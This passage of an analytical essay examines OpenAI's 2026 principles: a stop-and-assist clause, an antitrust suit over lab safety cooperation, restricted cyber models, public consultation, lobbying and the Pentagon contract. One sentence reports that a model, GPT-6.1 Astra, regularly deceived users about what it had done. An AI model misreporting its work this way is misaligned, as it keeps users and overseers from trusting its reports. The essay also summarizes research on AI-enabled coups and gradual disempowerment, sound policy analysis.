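OpenAI could help a rival substantially without abandoning its own work. For instance, the two companies could look for dangerous behavior in each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this with their public models in 2025 and published the results. They later came close to a further agreement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. The deal reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it "for unknown reasons", according to a summary quoted in Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each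 Other's AI* (2026).

Ehsan suggests several obstacles. A tester learns where a competitor's model is weak and could use its answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. A rival's written warning would also be damaging evidence if a company released the model anyway and someone was harmed. Musk, who had suggested a similar idea, said the liability "would be enormous".

These are good reasons for a company's lawyers to be nervous, but they are guesses about why this deal failed. Ehsan concludes that testing of this kind almost certainly can't stay voluntary. Voluntary testing worked at least once, in the 2025 exercise, although examining a public model exposes far fewer secrets than examining an unreleased one. The liability argument can also support testing, because a company afraid of ignoring a written warning has a strong reason to act on it.

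Cooperation seemed to pick up in September. Altman quickly endorsed Amodei's essay, and on 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that he compared this to airlines helping each other on safety. Lehane didn't think the companies needed an antitrust waiver, which is permission to coordinate in ways competition law might otherwise forbid. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver.

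Three days later, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. They claim that subscribers would get less for their money as a result (Vanderpool, 2026). They want triple damages and a court order ending the alleged agreement.

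According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs base their case on public statements and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's response as the acceptance. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to proceed without one as evidence of intent.

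The case looks fairly weak on its facts. Several executives can believe that the industry should slow down without agreeing with each other to do it. Nolan (2026) reported in *What AI slowdown?* that four days after the filing, OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other. This doesn't disprove the allegation, since companies could in theory hold back their most advanced research while competing on price, but subscribers were getting more for their money at the time.

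Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation, because plaintiffs may cite executives' public questions about whether cooperating is legal. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion?* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' view that binding safety rules should come from governments, which would at least be accountable to the public. But Congress had passed no such rules, and the companies had to decide what to do in the meantime.

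The same law would affect the stop-and-assist clause. Section 1 prohibits certain agreements, so OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop developing frontier models. Helping Anthropic would be riskier, because the companies would have to agree on terms, and antitrust lawyers worry about agreements under which a competitor leaves the market. The two might have to arrange it as a merger or a sale of assets and ask regulators to approve it. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an exemption, but as Claims Journal describes it, it covers sharing information about dangers such as loss of control over AI, which is much less than one lab ceasing to compete with another.

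### Was the clause unworkable?

There is a serious case that OpenAI could never have kept this promise. Altman told the court that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, Axios reported. Investors who supplied that money would fight any plan to help Anthropic win. Even if OpenAI stopped competing, Anthropic would still face Google, SpaceXAI and the Chinese labs, so it might feel just as hurried as before. But if it gained OpenAI's researchers and compute, it would have a larger lead over the others and could use some of that lead to work on safety.

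Vagueness is a weaker excuse, because OpenAI could have fixed it. It could have appointed a panel of independent experts, like the one in its 2025 agreement with Microsoft, and asked the panel to estimate the odds every six months. It could also have published in advance what help it would offer, and kept directors with financial stakes out of the decision, as it did for some votes in 2019. Estimating the odds two years ahead is harder than recognizing AGI once it exists, but forecasters routinely make such estimates.

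A precise trigger could speed up the race that the clause was supposed to calm. If OpenAI knew that falling six months behind would oblige it to stop, it might rush out a model to keep up. Judging the labs on their unreleased models would reduce that temptation, but they would still have an incentive to train models faster. Even so, a precise rule with known flaws would have been more useful than one that nobody can apply. OpenAI had eight years to write one, and its failure to do so suggests that it never seriously planned for having to stop competing.

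## Does wide access to AI spread power?

Wide access lets people use AI but gives them little control over it. In the principles, Altman worries about who will control superintelligence as well as who will use it, but his main remedy is access. *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026) reports that in September he again named concentrated power as one of the two biggest risks, alongside losing control of AI.

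"Power" can mean several things here. Take an accountant who does most of her work with ChatGPT:

| Kind of power | What she has | What OpenAI keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Using a model | She works faster and can take on harder jobs | The choice of which models and features her plan includes |
| Choosing a provider | She can move to Claude or Gemini | Whatever makes it a nuisance for her to leave |
| Controlling a model's rules and availability | She can set preferences within OpenAI's limits | The limits, the price and the right to withdraw the model |
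| Owning the returns | She keeps what she earns from her clients | The company's profits, which belong to its shareholders |

Wide access only guarantees that people can use a model. It doesn't give them a choice of providers, since a monopolist could serve everyone. Customers also don't gain control over a company's rules as their numbers grow, unless many of them leave together, as the people who boycotted ChatGPT in February tried to do. Using ChatGPT also doesn't give anyone a share in OpenAI, although the Foundation holds its stake for the public's benefit.

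Being able to use AI still matters a great deal. Suppose a landlord wrongly keeps a tenant's deposit. The landlord could always afford a lawyer, while the tenant had no legal advice. Now both can get decent advice from ChatGPT, which helps the tenant more. This is a good argument for Altman's principle, even if OpenAI keeps all the control. The argument is weaker if the landlord can buy a much better AI than the tenant can.

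### What free and paying users get

OpenAI passed a billion active users by August 2026, later than planned. By early December, ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly one in seven people on Earth. More than 100 million of them, or about one in twelve, paid for it, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026).

The share of OpenAI's weekly users who pay is growing. ARY News' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports* (2025) put it at roughly 5% in July 2025 and gave OpenAI's projection for 2030 as 8.5%. In February OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users, including over 50 million individual subscribers and over 9 million paying business users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. That made the share about 6.5%, and by December it was 8.3%. The ARY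 News figures seem to leave out business customers, so the rise is probably a bit smaller than it looks.

More people may find ChatGPT worth paying for. But OpenAI also reserves some of its best products for those who pay. Its "dots" are personal agents that work across someone's apps and take on continuing tasks, such as looking for an apartment or noticing that the internet bill has gone up. OpenAI introduced them in September for paying users only. Its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on 2 December, announced that the company was extending them worldwide to its Plus plan, which cost $20 a month in 2025. The plans it lists do not include the free version or the $8 plan with advertising. OpenAI expected many new subscribers from the $8 plan, according to Muppidi's *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year*. So some of the 100 million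 paying customers probably can't use dots either.

Altman told reporters to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday", according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). That is believable, because AI has quickly become cheaper and Meta already offers its own agent, Muse, for free. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, reported that OpenAI introduced a $500-a-month plan at the same event. A landlord with a lot of property could easily afford that, while most tenants couldn't.

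OpenAI's own staff also have new models before anyone else. Outsiders can't measure how far ahead the internal models are. But OpenAI was discussing Astra's dangers with Axios in early August and released the model on 3 September, so it had Astra at least about four weeks before the public did. It spent some of that time on safeguards, which is a good reason for a delay.

Even a head start of a few weeks could grow, because a lab can use a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic, evidently worried about this, announced on 30 November that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). But an internal model may not give a lab much of an advantage if it doesn't work properly. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and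 hadn't done.

### Competition between providers

The Decoder objected that Altman's two futures leave out competing providers, and on 30 November OpenAI acknowledged that competition helps to prevent concentrated power.

Competition does seem to limit OpenAI's power somewhat. Rivals slowed ChatGPT's growth enough for OpenAI to miss its target of a billion users by early 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If OpenAI doubled its prices, an accountant who uses ChatGPT could switch to Claude or Gemini the same day.

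Competition limits what any one company can impose on its users, but it doesn't give users a say in rules that all the companies share. The few competing companies may all refuse the same request because they fear the same lawsuit or disaster, and then the accountant won't get what she wants by changing providers.

Personal agents will also make it harder to switch AI companies. The technology journalist Casey Newton tested a dot that found his lease, checked his budget documents and turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule. OpenAI advertises that dots learn what matters to their users and get things done their way. Someone who switches after two years has to teach another agent all of that and reconnect every account. Regulators solved a similar problem for phones by letting people keep their numbers when they changed networks, and they could require AI companies to let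 customers take their agent's memory with them.

In the same November post, OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit might help competition by giving smaller labs time to catch up with the leader. It could also hurt competition if only the largest companies could afford to comply.

### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights transfers far more power than selling access to it. A hospital that has its own copy can modify the model and keep running it, even if the developer changes its terms or goes bankrupt. The largest models need expensive servers, so most people would still have to use them through a company. But any company can host an open model, so users who are cut off by one can switch to another.

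OpenAI released two open-weight models in 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI's most powerful models were still closed in August 2026 and that Anthropic had never released an open-weight model. Nearly all the major Chinese AI companies publish their models' weights. The best Chinese models seem to be some months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, although SiliconANGLE wrote that they were just as good. Even so, Chinese labs have done more than OpenAI to spread control over AI, whatever their motives.

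Altman doesn't promise open weights in the principles. He mentions weights only once, when he recalls that OpenAI was nervous about publishing those of GPT-2, its 2019 language model. He now calls that worry misplaced. He concludes from it that OpenAI should release its systems in stages, but one could equally take it as a reason to publish more weights.

OpenAI has a respectable reason to hold back a model's weights. It can fix or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights once it has published them, and users can then train the safeguards away.

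### Who may use the strongest cyber models

Cybersecurity is a hard test for the democratization principle. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber risk. Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI decided to release the model widely but limit its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. The company admitted that the restriction would also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Fried (2026) in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*.

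A specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, followed on 5 November. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working exploits, or methods of attack, for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those flaws were new. These exploits could let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take complete control of it. The researchers exploited more than five times as many Linux flaws as were exploited in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading cyber model at the time.

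OpenAI decides who may use these abilities through a program called Daybreak, which has two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI gives these terms:

| Access | What users get | Who can have it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Astra with standard safeguards; no specialized cyber models | Anyone whose account includes the model |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on some models, including GPT-6 Sol, but not on Astra | Approved organizations and individuals |
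| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals on Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra; use of GPT-5.6 Cyber | Approved organizations, with stronger checks |
| Daybreak Red with a further approval | GPT-6 Cyber | Organizations that OpenAI approves for this model |

A bank's security team can apply for Red, but a programmer who maintains a free software library in her spare time can apply only for Blue. She needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key for signing in, and OpenAI may still turn her down. Even if OpenAI accepts her, Astra will refuse some work it would do for the bank, although criminals may be just as interested in her library. OpenAI makes a few exceptions for individuals, but they can't apply for Red directly.

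OpenAI doesn't guarantee access with any purchase, which is fairer than an auction. But one of its criteria is an applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which probably favors large organizations. OpenAI also says it is working on having Astra refuse fewer requests from Blue customers. Shao reported in November that more organizations and individual researchers were joining early tests of Astra through Blue, so the programmer may not have to wait long.

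The restrictions affect people's work. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many cyber defenders had complained that general-purpose models refused too much, and GPT-5.6 Cyber answered 95% of requests for advanced security work in OpenAI's tests.

OpenAI writes in *Daybreak securing the world* that defensive cyber abilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few" and that defenders everywhere need "democratized access". In the next paragraph, it offers to help "approved defenders". OpenAI may well give its cyber models to thousands of organizations, which would spread their use widely, but it would still decide which organizations to approve.

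People outside the program benefit too. Security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks can build the models into products they sell, and everyone who runs Linux is safer once its developers have fixed the new flaws. These people get protection without power, which is enough for most of them, since hardly anyone wants to write Linux exploits. But they depend on OpenAI to make good choices about who gets access.

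Anthropic restricts its own strongest cyber abilities in much the same way. Amodei warned in June that the company's Mythos model posed "very real risks" to cybersecurity and could do great damage in the wrong hands. Anthropic's Glasswing program gives vetted users abilities that its public models might block. Google has gone further than OpenAI by offering vetted defenders its leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, without cyber guardrails. OpenAI still kept standard safeguards on Astra for Blue customers.

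OpenAI and Anthropic differ more in how they talk about these restrictions than in the restrictions themselves. SiliconANGLE took Altman's remark of 23 August about trading liberty for safety as a reference to Amodei. Nine days later, OpenAI announced its limits on Astra. OpenAI was right to set them, because giving everyone a tool that can break into well-protected systems would have been reckless. But such limits mean that access spreads power least where AI is most powerful.

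### Research on concentrated power and on diffusion

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the most direct argument for spreading dangerous abilities beyond one lab. People who seize power illegally have always needed help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a few leaders could seize power without their help. The danger grows if AI systems are loyal to particular leaders, if someone secretly builds such loyalty into them, or if one group has exclusive access to abilities such as hacking and military planning.

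To reduce that last danger, the three researchers want several independent parties to share the strongest abilities, a much more modest proposal than giving them to everyone. A legislature, the courts and a few rival companies might be enough to stop a small group from gaining a decisive advantage. On this view, Daybreak is a reasonable compromise if the approved organizations really are independent of OpenAI and the government.

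*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower danger. Governments and companies serve people reasonably well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over most of that work, people could lose their influence without anyone seizing power. Universal access would do little to prevent this. The accountant could have an excellent personal AGI and still lose her clients to companies that employ no accountants, and a government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to her. This is a serious problem for Altman's argument that people will gain power by using AI, because much of ordinary people's power today comes from governments and companies needing them.

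Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang see more danger in AI spreading too far. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they compare AI to nuclear and biological technology and argue that governments should keep the weights of dangerous models, and the most advanced chips, away from terrorists and other rogue actors. If one person uses a model to start a pandemic, the fact that a hundred million others use it carefully doesn't make up for the harm.

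Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reply to this kind of argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think restrictions to stop AI from spreading would be very hard to enforce and would concentrate the technology in a few companies. If most of the economy then relied on the same few models, one flaw could cause failures everywhere. They would rather strengthen society's defenses, much as Altman proposes under the principle of resilience.

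Both sides could be right about different dangers. Software developers can often fix a flaw within days and send the fix to millions of machines, so in cybersecurity it makes sense to give defenders access first and then widen it. Vaccines take far longer to develop and distribute, so a model that could help an amateur make a new pathogen might need to stay restricted for years, even if that leaves more power with the lab that controls it.

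### What would settle the question

In the Senra interview, Altman predicted that the world was about to see its greatest ever boom in people starting small businesses, which would help his case. If these new firms took customers from large ones and kept most of the profit, their owners would gain economic power by using AI. But much of that power would go to the AI provider if the firms depended on one company's agents and paid it more each year.

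Altman's case would also look stronger if free users got agents like dots within a year or two, if people could take their agent's memory to a competitor, and if ordinary defenders such as the programmer got the cyber functions that OpenAI held back in September 2026. The Decoder's objection would look stronger if those functions stayed restricted long after developers had fixed the flaws, or if labs kept their best models to themselves for longer and longer.

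Open-weight models may soon show whether the fears about diffusion are justified. If the best ones are only months behind the leading closed models, anyone will be able to download a model with Astra's cyber abilities fairly soon, whatever OpenAI and Anthropic decide. Defenders might have fixed enough software by then that this does little harm, and the labs could then safely restrict much less. If small groups of criminals instead began using open models to shut down hospitals, Hendrycks and his coauthors would have a much stronger argument than the other side.

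## Who decides about AI

Besides wide access, Altman wants "key decisions about AI" to come from democratic processes and egalitarian principles, not only from AI labs. American states have settled a few such questions by passing laws, and OpenAI now supports several of those laws. OpenAI has also asked the public how ChatGPT should behave. But it doesn't seem to have given the public a say in bigger decisions, such as whether to build a more dangerous model or work for the military.

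### What the promise could require

Altman doesn't name a mechanism or specify which decisions are key. By writing "not just", he also leaves the labs a share of the decisions, without indicating how large. Suppose the question were whether ChatGPT should write political messages tailored to individual voters. The public could take part in at least four ways:

- A legislature could ban the practice or allow it, and the courts would enforce the law.
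- OpenAI could hold a public consultation, read the replies and then decide for itself.
- A citizens' panel, whose members a lottery would select, could hear from experts, debate the question and make a recommendation.
- Independent auditors could check whether ChatGPT followed the rule, whoever had written it.

Only legislation would reliably take the decision away from OpenAI. A panel could also do so, but only if OpenAI promised in advance to follow its recommendation. Auditors wouldn't decide anything, but without them a rule might have no effect in practice.

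"Egalitarian" presumably means that everyone's view should count equally, whether or not they pay for ChatGPT and wherever they live. US federal laws can't fully achieve that. ChatGPT has more than three times as many weekly users as the United States has people, so most users can't vote for Congress.

In its June policy agenda, OpenAI repeated Altman's promise to resist the consolidation of power but left out the sentence about democratic processes. The omission probably isn't a retreat, because OpenAI cut all five principles to their opening sentences and later in the agenda wrote that democracies "will play an essential role" in giving people a say over AI.

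### Asking the public how ChatGPT should behave

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each to teams that would test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In January 2024 it announced a team called Collective Alignment to build on their work. When it released a new version of the Model Spec in early 2025, OpenAI mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a fuller attempt, with more than 1,000 participants living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each read 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec.

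The participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. If OpenAI compared the answers in pairs, as seems likely, random guessing would have scored 50%, so the 80% may be less impressive than it sounds. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already learned from data about human preferences, so it may have agreed with people for reasons that had little to do with the Model Spec.

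OpenAI had a reasoning model look for patterns in the rankings and draft changes to address the disagreements, while a researcher read the responses and drafted others. Staff then reviewed the proposals, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or as impractical. The changes included new guidance on political content, according to LLMBase (2025). OpenAI didn't show the final proposals to the participants, so nobody checked whether it had understood them. It was also less willing to change its highest-ranking rules, which users and developers can't override, so the public had the least influence over those rules.

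OpenAI chose the survey questions and made the decisions, which is a bigger limitation than the sample size. A thousand people is a respectable number for a survey. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an experiment involving Anthropic in which participants had more control. They used Polis, an online platform where people write statements and vote on one another's. The researchers turned the results into a "constitution", a list of principles in plain language, and trained a model to follow it. The researchers still ran the process, but participants could raise subjects that nobody at the company had thought of.

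In its account of how it approaches the Model Spec, OpenAI writes that mechanisms like collective alignment help "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. That is far too much to expect from a survey about chatbot answers, especially one that OpenAI was free to ignore. OpenAI was more modest in its report on the survey, where it called the work an early experiment and listed legitimacy among its concerns. The survey had one clear advantage over legislation in that about two-thirds of the participants lived outside the United States.

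### AI laws and lobbying

OpenAI moved toward supporting stricter AI laws in 2026. It had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, and some of its employees told the company they were disappointed. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that within weeks OpenAI had dropped its support for that bill and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315. In the June agenda, OpenAI supports SB 315 and two other state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It praises their whistleblower protections and enforceable duties for developers.

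The federal testing OpenAI wants would give people outside the labs much better information, especially since the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would also have to create a system of independent assessors. But the agenda doesn't specify whether the center could stop a release, and without that power the lab would still make the final decision.

OpenAI supports overriding state AI laws only once a "comprehensive federal framework" is in place. Congress is no less democratic than a state legislature, so this isn't undemocratic in principle. The danger is that Congress might pass a weak law that cancels stronger ones in California or New York. OpenAI's condition gives some protection against that, but how much depends on what counts as comprehensive.

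OpenAI spends a fairly modest but growing amount on federal lobbying. It spent a company record of $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and a new record of $1.2 million in the second, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Anthropic spent more in both quarters, at $1.6 million and $1.97 million. Golem (2026) reports that OpenAI's total for the half-year was nearly double the 2025 figure.

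POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, up 22% from the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, while The Next Web's figures add up to $4.4 million, so POGO seems to count some spending that the other outlets leave out.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation. That is an exaggeration, since Anthropic is among the biggest spenders and has supported groups that want stricter rules. But people who fear for their jobs or dislike a nearby data center have far less access to legislators than OpenAI or Anthropic.

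### Money in elections

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has given much more political money than OpenAI itself. Most of his went to super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The information below on lobbying and personal donations comes from federal records, as reported by Golem, Gizmodo and Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*. The information on the company's political donations comes from what OpenAI stated on 1 June 2026.

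| Who paid | For what | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Federal lobbying, first half of 2026 | $2.22 million | Golem |
| OpenAI | Super PACs, candidates and campaigns | Nothing, as of June 2026 | OpenAI |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future, 2025 | $25 million | Gizmodo |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump, 2025 | $25 million | Gizmodo |
| Seven OpenAI employees | Guardrails Alliance, which supports candidates who favor tighter safety rules | More than $215,000 | Fearn |

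The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 with a promised $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported that the group planned to support AI-friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it thought were holding the industry back. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists $25 million each from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The Brockmans' gift was about a third of the $75.8 million the group had received by the end of June.

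Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. It and a rival network, Public First, spent $21.3 million for or against him, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Public First supports tighter regulation, and its donors include Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an affiliated nonprofit on the condition that none of the money went to elections.

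In June, OpenAI praised the RAISE Act in its policy agenda. Leading the Future, a super PAC that OpenAI's president had helped to fund, had just spent millions opposing the act's sponsor, Bores, who lost his primary that month. The super PAC eventually endorsed the act as well.

OpenAI says that Brockman gave the money in a personal capacity and that no outside group speaks for the company. But the separation may never have been complete. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, advised on setting up Leading the Future, and OpenAI didn't mention this in its June statement. Nathan Leamer, who runs an affiliated nonprofit called Build American AI, told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project, and that the "corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said that neither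 it nor the Brockmans had given to Build American AI.

Leamer may have been speaking loosely and meant Brockman's money. Public records can't settle this, because Build American AI doesn't have to disclose its donors. There is good evidence that an OpenAI executive helped create the network, but the only evidence that the company paid for any of it is a disputed remark.

The Brockmans had been expected to give Leading the Future another $25 million in 2026. In June, Greg Brockman told staff that he had no plans to do so and felt "terrible" about how much of a distraction the group had become (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for his decision.

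Voters' hostility to AI may also have made the money less useful. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, though it had $34 million on hand, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Sledge found that the AI super PACs had mostly avoided close races, which campaign finance experts attributed to public anger over data centers and jobs.

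Brockman has the right to spend his own money on politics, but a couple who can give $25 million have far more influence over who writes AI laws than almost any other voters. That is hard to reconcile with the "egalitarian principles" Altman wants for decisions about AI.

### The Pentagon contract

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to add language permitting "any lawful use" to its AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, three days to accept all lawful uses, and the company refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic argued that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic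 surveillance violates fundamental rights, as reported in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

OpenAI reached its own agreement the next day and published parts of it on 28 February. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the military may use its models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI says it nevertheless has three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as giving citizens "social credit" scores.

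The published contract terms are narrower than those red lines. One clause bars the Department from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where law, regulation or the Department's own policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes couldn't loosen the limits. This isn't obvious from the excerpt, which gives a date for the Department's policy on testing autonomous weapons but not for the rules on human control.

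OpenAI relies more on technical control. Its models run only in the cloud, not on weapons. It runs its own safety filters, keeps staff with security clearances involved, and can end the contract if the government breaks the terms. *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* objects that the public has to take all of this on trust. That is a fair complaint about classified work, although OpenAI's own staff might notice a violation that outsiders couldn't.

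The surveillance terms were weaker at first. They prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which seemed to leave room for monitoring with some constraints. On 2 March OpenAI announced a new clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The users who boycotted ChatGPT may have helped bring about this improvement, but OpenAI's only stated reason is that it wanted to make its principles clear.

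There is a good democratic argument for letting the government set the limits. Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Amodei or Altman. A military also needs to know that its tools will work. The appeals court that later heard Anthropic's case took seriously Hegseth's warning about overly constrained models "shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

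The argument for the developer is that it knows more about how its models fail, and that refusing a sale doesn't give it control of the military. The Pentagon had another supplier within a day. "Lawful" is also a weak standard for a new technology. An agency might legally buy millions of people's location records, but the legislators who allowed this may not have foreseen an AI system that could read them all and profile each person.

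The democratic argument would be much stronger if Congress had debated these uses and voted on them. Instead, Hegseth, an appointed official, issued the directive, and his department negotiated with the companies in private. OpenAI wrote that the right path required "deep collaboration between AI efforts and the democratic process", but a contract with one department is a poor substitute for that. OpenAI also didn't leave everything to the government, because it kept full discretion over its safety filters. Both companies wanted to set some limits. Anthropic insisted on contract terms that ruled out certain uses even if they were legal, while OpenAI tied its original terms mostly to existing law and relied on technology for the rest.

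On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic's Claude models a supply chain risk, and the Department soon ordered its staff to remove them within 180 days. OpenAI opposed the designation and said it had asked the government to offer all labs the same terms it had received.

The courts have disagreed about whether the government went too far. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down a parallel designation under a different law. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Lin called it "unlawful retaliation". Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but couldn't punish Anthropic for saying no. A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one and rejected the retaliation claim.

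Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*), and says the designation has already cost it billions of dollars in business. The outcome also matters to OpenAI, whose final safeguard is the right to end its contract. OpenAI would be much less likely to use that right if the government could respond with the same designation.

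## Empowerment: how much freedom users get

Unlike the Pentagon, which negotiated its terms with OpenAI, ordinary users have to accept the limits the company sets. In his second principle, empowerment, Altman promises to give users the autonomy they need and to "allow as much as we reasonably can". He also accepts a responsibility to minimize catastrophic harm, "local harms" and "corrosive societal effects".

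He doesn't explain these terms, but examples are easy to find. A model that helped someone create a pathogen could cause a catastrophe, while one that helped a man find his ex-wife's new address would do local harm. It would be corrosive if millions of people gradually stopped talking to their friends because a chatbot was easier company. Effects like this are the hardest to prevent because each conversation might look harmless.

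When freedom and safety conflict, Altman would be cautious while the risks are uncertain and relax the limits as evidence comes in. He doesn't specify what evidence would be enough or who should gather it. OpenAI can ask experts to test whether a model helps with dangerous chemistry before releasing it. But to find out whether a chatbot makes people lonelier, researchers would have to follow users for months and compare them with similar people who didn't use it. OpenAI has the best data for such a study, but it has a financial interest in the result, so independent researchers should be involved.

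A limit also stops OpenAI from gathering evidence about the use it restricts. If ChatGPT never writes erotica, OpenAI can't learn from ChatGPT whether erotica harms its users. It would have to run a small trial or study the users of a less restrictive competitor. If it did neither, it could stay cautious forever without breaking Altman's rule.

### Who can instruct a model

OpenAI applies the principle mainly through the Model Spec, which gives every instruction a level of authority. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. The October 2025 version listed five levels (OpenAI, 2025), and Mowshowitz found the order essentially unchanged a year later.

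| Level | Who sets it | Can a user change it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI | No | No help with making biological weapons |
| System | OpenAI, which can vary it by product or by the user's age | No | No explicit erotica |
| Developer | A company that builds an app on the model | No | A bank's assistant discusses only banking |
| User | The user, or OpenAI by default | Yes, by asking | No insults, unless someone asks for a roast |
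| Guideline | OpenAI by default | Yes, even by implication | No swearing, unless someone wants a realistic pirate |

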